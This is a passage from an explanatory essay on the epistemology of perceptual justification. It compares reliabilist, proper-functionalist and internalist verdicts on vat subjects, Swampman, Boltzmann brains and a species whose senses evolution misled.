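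According to the Internet Encyclopedia, this has an odd consequence. Rosa would be right to think that the beliefs she has formed since her capture are justified, but wrong to infer that they came from reliable processes. Majors and Sawyer could answer that her inference is correct if "reliable" means reliable in her home world. Most people presumably don't mean that by the word.

### One brain and one computer

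The home world is harder to identify for someone who has always been in a vat. Altschul imagines a universe that arose at random and contains only a brain and a computer. The brain has no ancestors, and nobody programmed the computer. The brain then has an experience that feels just like seeing a red cube. On Altschul's view, the experience doesn't represent a red cube, because neither the brain nor any ancestor of it has ever dealt with red things or cubes. The belief that follows isn't about a red cube either, even if the brain would express it as "There is a red cube before me."

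Altschul considers three suggestions from Putnam for what the belief might be about: a cube in the computer-generated image, the electrical impulses that cause the experience, or the part of the program that sends them. All three are present whenever the brain has this experience, so the belief is true on any of these readings. The brain's home world is then the vat, and its beliefs there are as reliable as ours are here, so if they are justified, they are not a counterexample to reliabilism.

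Alternatively, the belief might not be about anything. The philosopher Gareth Evans argued that someone who tries to think "that cube is red" when there is no cube hasn't thought anything. If he is right, the brain has no belief that could be justified. Altschul adds that even if Evans is wrong, we can hardly judge whether a belief is justified when we can't say what it is. The internalist needs the brain to have a belief that describes the world without referring to anything in it. That belief must also be justified, unreliably formed, and clear enough to be true or false. Altschul doubts that the brain could have such a belief.

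Vicki has been in a vat all her life too, but she has human ancestors. Altschul allows that creatures can inherit what their perceptual states represent. For instance, an animal may react with alarm to a kind of predator that died out before it was born. Vicki's sight may therefore represent round and grey things because her ancestors saw such things. But she learned about ducks from the computer, so her thoughts about "ducks" may be about something in the program. In that case she has no single home world. She would be wrong that something round and grey is in front of her, but right that there is a "duck".

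Altschul doesn't defend content externalism, and an internalist can reject it and hold that how an experience feels is enough to determine what it represents. On that view, the lifelong vat subject has the same thoughts as Norma, and nearly all the thoughts she has about her surroundings are false. The view has some appeal, because a woman who thinks she has hands and a garden but has always been a brain in a tank seems badly mistaken about her life. It is strange to defend reliabilism by saying that she is right about nearly everything.

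Rosa's case is a problem for Altschul even if content externalism is true. He thinks that after enough years in the vat, her thoughts would come to be about the vat. The internalist therefore needs a period in which her truth ratio has fallen too low for justification but her thoughts are still about ducks. Altschul says it isn't obvious that there would be such a period, and that the internalist has to show there would. With a threshold of 0.9, though, the period would begin after only 20 months, and it is hard to believe that someone who knew real ducks for thirty years would have stopped thinking about them by then. Reliabilists who measure reliability in normal or home-world conditions avoid this problem, because they don't count her failures in the vat.

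### A man made by lightning

Some theories give the past a different role. Bergmann (2004), in *Externalist justification without reliability*, argued that since a demon's victim can have justified beliefs, justification doesn't require reliability. He proposed that it requires proper function instead. Graham (2023), in *Proper Functionalism and the Organizational Theory of Functions*, sets out Bergmann's conditions. A belief is justified if and only if the faculties that produce it

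1. are working properly,
2. have the function of producing true beliefs, and
3. are reliable in the environments for which they were "designed", whether by a designer or by natural selection.

Condition 3 shows that Bergmann dropped only the requirement of reliability in the believer's present surroundings. According to the *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of his later book, *Justification Without Awareness*, his view is not a kind of reliabilism. Graham agrees with the review about what the theory requires, but calls it reliabilist in a sense because of condition 3.

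Critics of such theories often cite Swampman, whom Donald Davidson invented in 1987. Lightning destroys Davidson beside a swamp and, by chance, rearranges the molecules of a dead tree into an exact copy of him. The copy walks away, talking as Davidson would have. Swampman has no designer or ancestors, yet Ernest Sosa thought he could have beliefs good enough for knowledge soon after his creation, if not immediately. Laurence BonJour imagined Frank, who also comes into existence by chance, gets an education and a demanding job, and seems to add to human knowledge.

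Graham replies that these critics overlook two other sources of functions, self-maintenance and learning, which don't require ancestors. Swampman's eyes keep him from walking into the swamp, so he stays alive, and his body renews his eyes. He also learns by trial and error which ways of judging distance work. So his sight can soon acquire the function of reliably forming true beliefs, and the conditions in which it does so become normal for it. Frank also has plenty of time to acquire such functions before anyone gives him a job.

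Swampman has no functions when he is created, so on Graham's theory none of his beliefs are justified. Graham argues that this is less strange than it sounds. Davidson's memories came from past experiences, while Swampman's came from lightning. If Davidson sees a red ball rolling down a hill, light from the ball causes his experience, which causes his belief. Swampman may begin with the same experience and belief, but no light has reached his eyes yet and neither state has caused the other.

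The argument about memory won't persuade an internalist who thinks how a memory seems now can justify a belief. The argument about the ball is better, since many internalists also require a belief to be based on the experience that supports it. But it applies only to the first instant. A second later, Swampman can base a new belief on what he sees, though his sight has hardly had time to acquire a function.

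Graham says our intuitions about this short period are, or ought to be, "wobbly". He adds that most philosophers who study how thoughts get their content deny that Swampman has definite thoughts at first. If Swampman acquires thoughts and functions through the same successful dealings with the world, there may be no time at which he has beliefs but no functions. But those dealings seem enough to justify his beliefs, so one might ask why we need to appeal to functions at all. Graham could answer that functions explain why Swampman's beliefs would still be justified if someone later put him in a vat.

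This reply doesn't help with a Boltzmann brain, a brain that forms by chance without a body or a past. Graham imagines one that exactly matches a human brain at some moment, in a pool of nutrients on an otherwise barren rock. It has never interacted with its surroundings, so no conditions are normal for its sight. Graham thinks such a brain may be possible but wouldn't have a mind, and he doubts there could be disembodied spirits for a demon to deceive. Internalists who think an exact copy of Norma's brain would have Norma's experiences will say its beliefs are as justified as hers. Here the two sides disagree about what it takes to have a mind before they reach the question of justification.

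### Billy, Zork and a red ball

Bergmann also answered the Swampman case by suggesting that our verdicts about Swampman's beliefs waver along with our opinions about whether there is any way he is supposed to work. Boyce and Moon (*In Defense of Proper Functionalism*, 2016) disagree. They argue that if we keep firmly in mind that there is no such way, and then picture him having conversations and writing philosophy papers, he still seems to know things.

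Boyce and Moon trace this reaction to a general principle. If one person's belief is warranted, and another person comes to hold the same belief in the same way in similar surroundings, then the second person's belief is warranted too. A belief is warranted, in their sense, if it has whatever turns a true belief into knowledge. They use infant psychology to argue that the principle is false.

Babies seem to know, without learning it, that objects still exist when hidden. At four months they can predict where a moving object will reappear from behind a screen, and by nine months they reliably search for missing objects. Boyce and Moon imagine a baby, Billy, whose birth defect makes him believe that red objects cease to exist when they go out of sight. Aliens take him to a planet where certain red balls do vanish as soon as any observer stops looking at them. Zork, an alien child, naturally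 tends to believe that they vanish. Billy and Zork watch one of these balls go behind a screen, the same processes occur in their brains, and both correctly believe that the ball is gone. Boyce and Moon judge that Zork's belief is warranted but Billy's isn't, because Billy's defect merely happens to suit the planet. They conclude that warrant depends on how a creature is supposed to work, or at least on its species.

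The example is a good objection to the general principle, but a narrower principle could still support the verdict on Swampman. Someone could add that the second believer's process mustn't be a malfunction. The revised principle no longer applies to Billy but still covers Swampman, who can't malfunction if there is no way he is supposed to work. Malfunction might prevent knowledge even if knowledge doesn't require proper function. Boyce and Moon also acknowledge that some internalists will say both children are justified, since it seems to each that the ball has gone. Their argument therefore does more to defend theories of knowledge than to settle whether vat subjects have justified beliefs.

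### A species that evolution misled

Chance creatures have no normal conditions at first, but a species could have normal conditions in which its senses mislead it. A species that hunts ducks, for example, could have evolved to risk false alarms, like Burge's nervous rabbit. Its members would have experiences of ducks whenever the reeds moved, and only one in twenty of these experiences would come from a duck. Ines belongs to such a species, but computers have raised her in a vat next to Vicki's and given her exactly the same experiences as Vicki.

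Ines and Vicki are both wrong about every duck, and if their experiences represent the same things, they are exactly alike mentally. Internalists say the two are equally justified. On Graham's theory, Vicki's beliefs about ducks are justified and Ines's aren't, because recognising ducks was reliable where Vicki's ancestors lived but not where Ines's did. In the table, "justified" means having Graham's first grade of justification.

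| Believer | Conditions normal for her or his sight | Justified for Graham? | Justified for internalists? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa, captured last night | ordinary surroundings | yes | yes |
| Vicki, in a vat from birth | her ancestors' surroundings | yes | yes |
| Swampman at his creation | none | no | yes, if he has Davidson's thoughts |
| Swampman later on | the surroundings he has coped with | yes | yes |
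| Boltzmann brain | none | no | yes, if it has a mind |
| Ines, on the subject of ducks | surroundings that misled her ancestors | no | yes |

Bergmann's third condition excludes Ines too. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he conceded in 2006 that only some of our deceived counterparts have justified beliefs. He could include her by dropping the condition and requiring only that her faculties work properly and have the function of producing true beliefs. But he also wanted proper function to explain how justification is connected with truth, and without the third condition, a person's beliefs could be justified even if beliefs of that kind had never been mostly true anywhere.

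We might be in Ines's position on some subjects. Some philosophers think that nothing is really coloured. If they are right, human colour vision has always been misleading, even in full sunlight. The Internet Encyclopedia objects that home-world reliabilists would then have to say that nobody has ever been justified in believing that grass is green. Home-world reliabilists could answer that "green" refers to whatever feature of grass regularly caused our ancestors' experiences, so the belief is true. This answer uses content externalism, as Altschul's defence of the lifelong vat subject did.

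### If we had always been deceived

Graham accepts that, on his theory, if human perception were unreliable even in its normal conditions, experience would justify no one's beliefs about their surroundings, including Norma's beliefs about ducks, whether or not they were in a vat. A demon who began deceiving us last week wouldn't have this effect, because our sight would still have developed in normal conditions. Goldman's 1986 theory avoided this result by measuring reliability in worlds that fit our general beliefs, even if those beliefs are false.

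Graham explains the concession by way of two claims that philosophers once held together, that perceptual experience justifies beliefs in every possible world and that justification has to be a reliable route to truth. Descartes could accept both because he thought that God exists in every possible world and wouldn't let our senses systematically deceive us. Berkeley and Kant could accept both because, in different ways, they thought that the world we perceive is made out of experience. Few philosophers now hold either view. Natural selection gives no such guarantee, because it favours accurate perception only when accuracy helps organisms survive and reproduce. Graham concludes that we have to choose between the two claims, and he keeps the claim that justification requires reliability.

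Internalists can reply that Graham never fully accommodated the original intuition. In their first story, Lehrer and Cohen said that we would be as justified as ever if a demon were deceiving us, and they didn't specify when the deception began. Graham agrees with them only if human perception was once reliable. Internalists think that Vicki is justified because she responds to her experience as Norma does, and Ines does that too. If Graham's theory implies that Vicki is justified but Ines is not, they will say that it misidentifies what justifies Vicki.

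The Internet Encyclopedia describes a related argument by the philosopher Mark Nelson, who thinks that we can tell by reflection alone that perception justifies beliefs. On Graham's theory, we can't know this without knowing something about how our senses developed.

A reliabilist can answer that the verdict on Vicki does not establish a rule for all possible perceivers. People who hear her story probably picture a human being unlucky enough to be in a vat, not a member of a species whose eyes have always misled it. They may feel the same about Ines, but they have to explain why an experience that was never a good sign of ducks anywhere her kind lived is a reason to believe that a duck is there. An internalist may say that the experience is a reason because it presents a duck to her, and a reliabilist will ask why that should count in favour of the belief.

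Graham also thinks that evolution made much of human perception reliable. If so, his concession doesn't take away any of our justification. This wouldn't convince a sceptic, but it doesn't need to.

A reliabilist can soften the verdict on Ines by saying that she is perfectly rational, although her beliefs about ducks aren't justified. Lyons already says this about Vicki. A reliabilist who treats the two women differently has to hold that what happened to their ancestors affects whether they are justified now, even though neither of them could ever find out about it.
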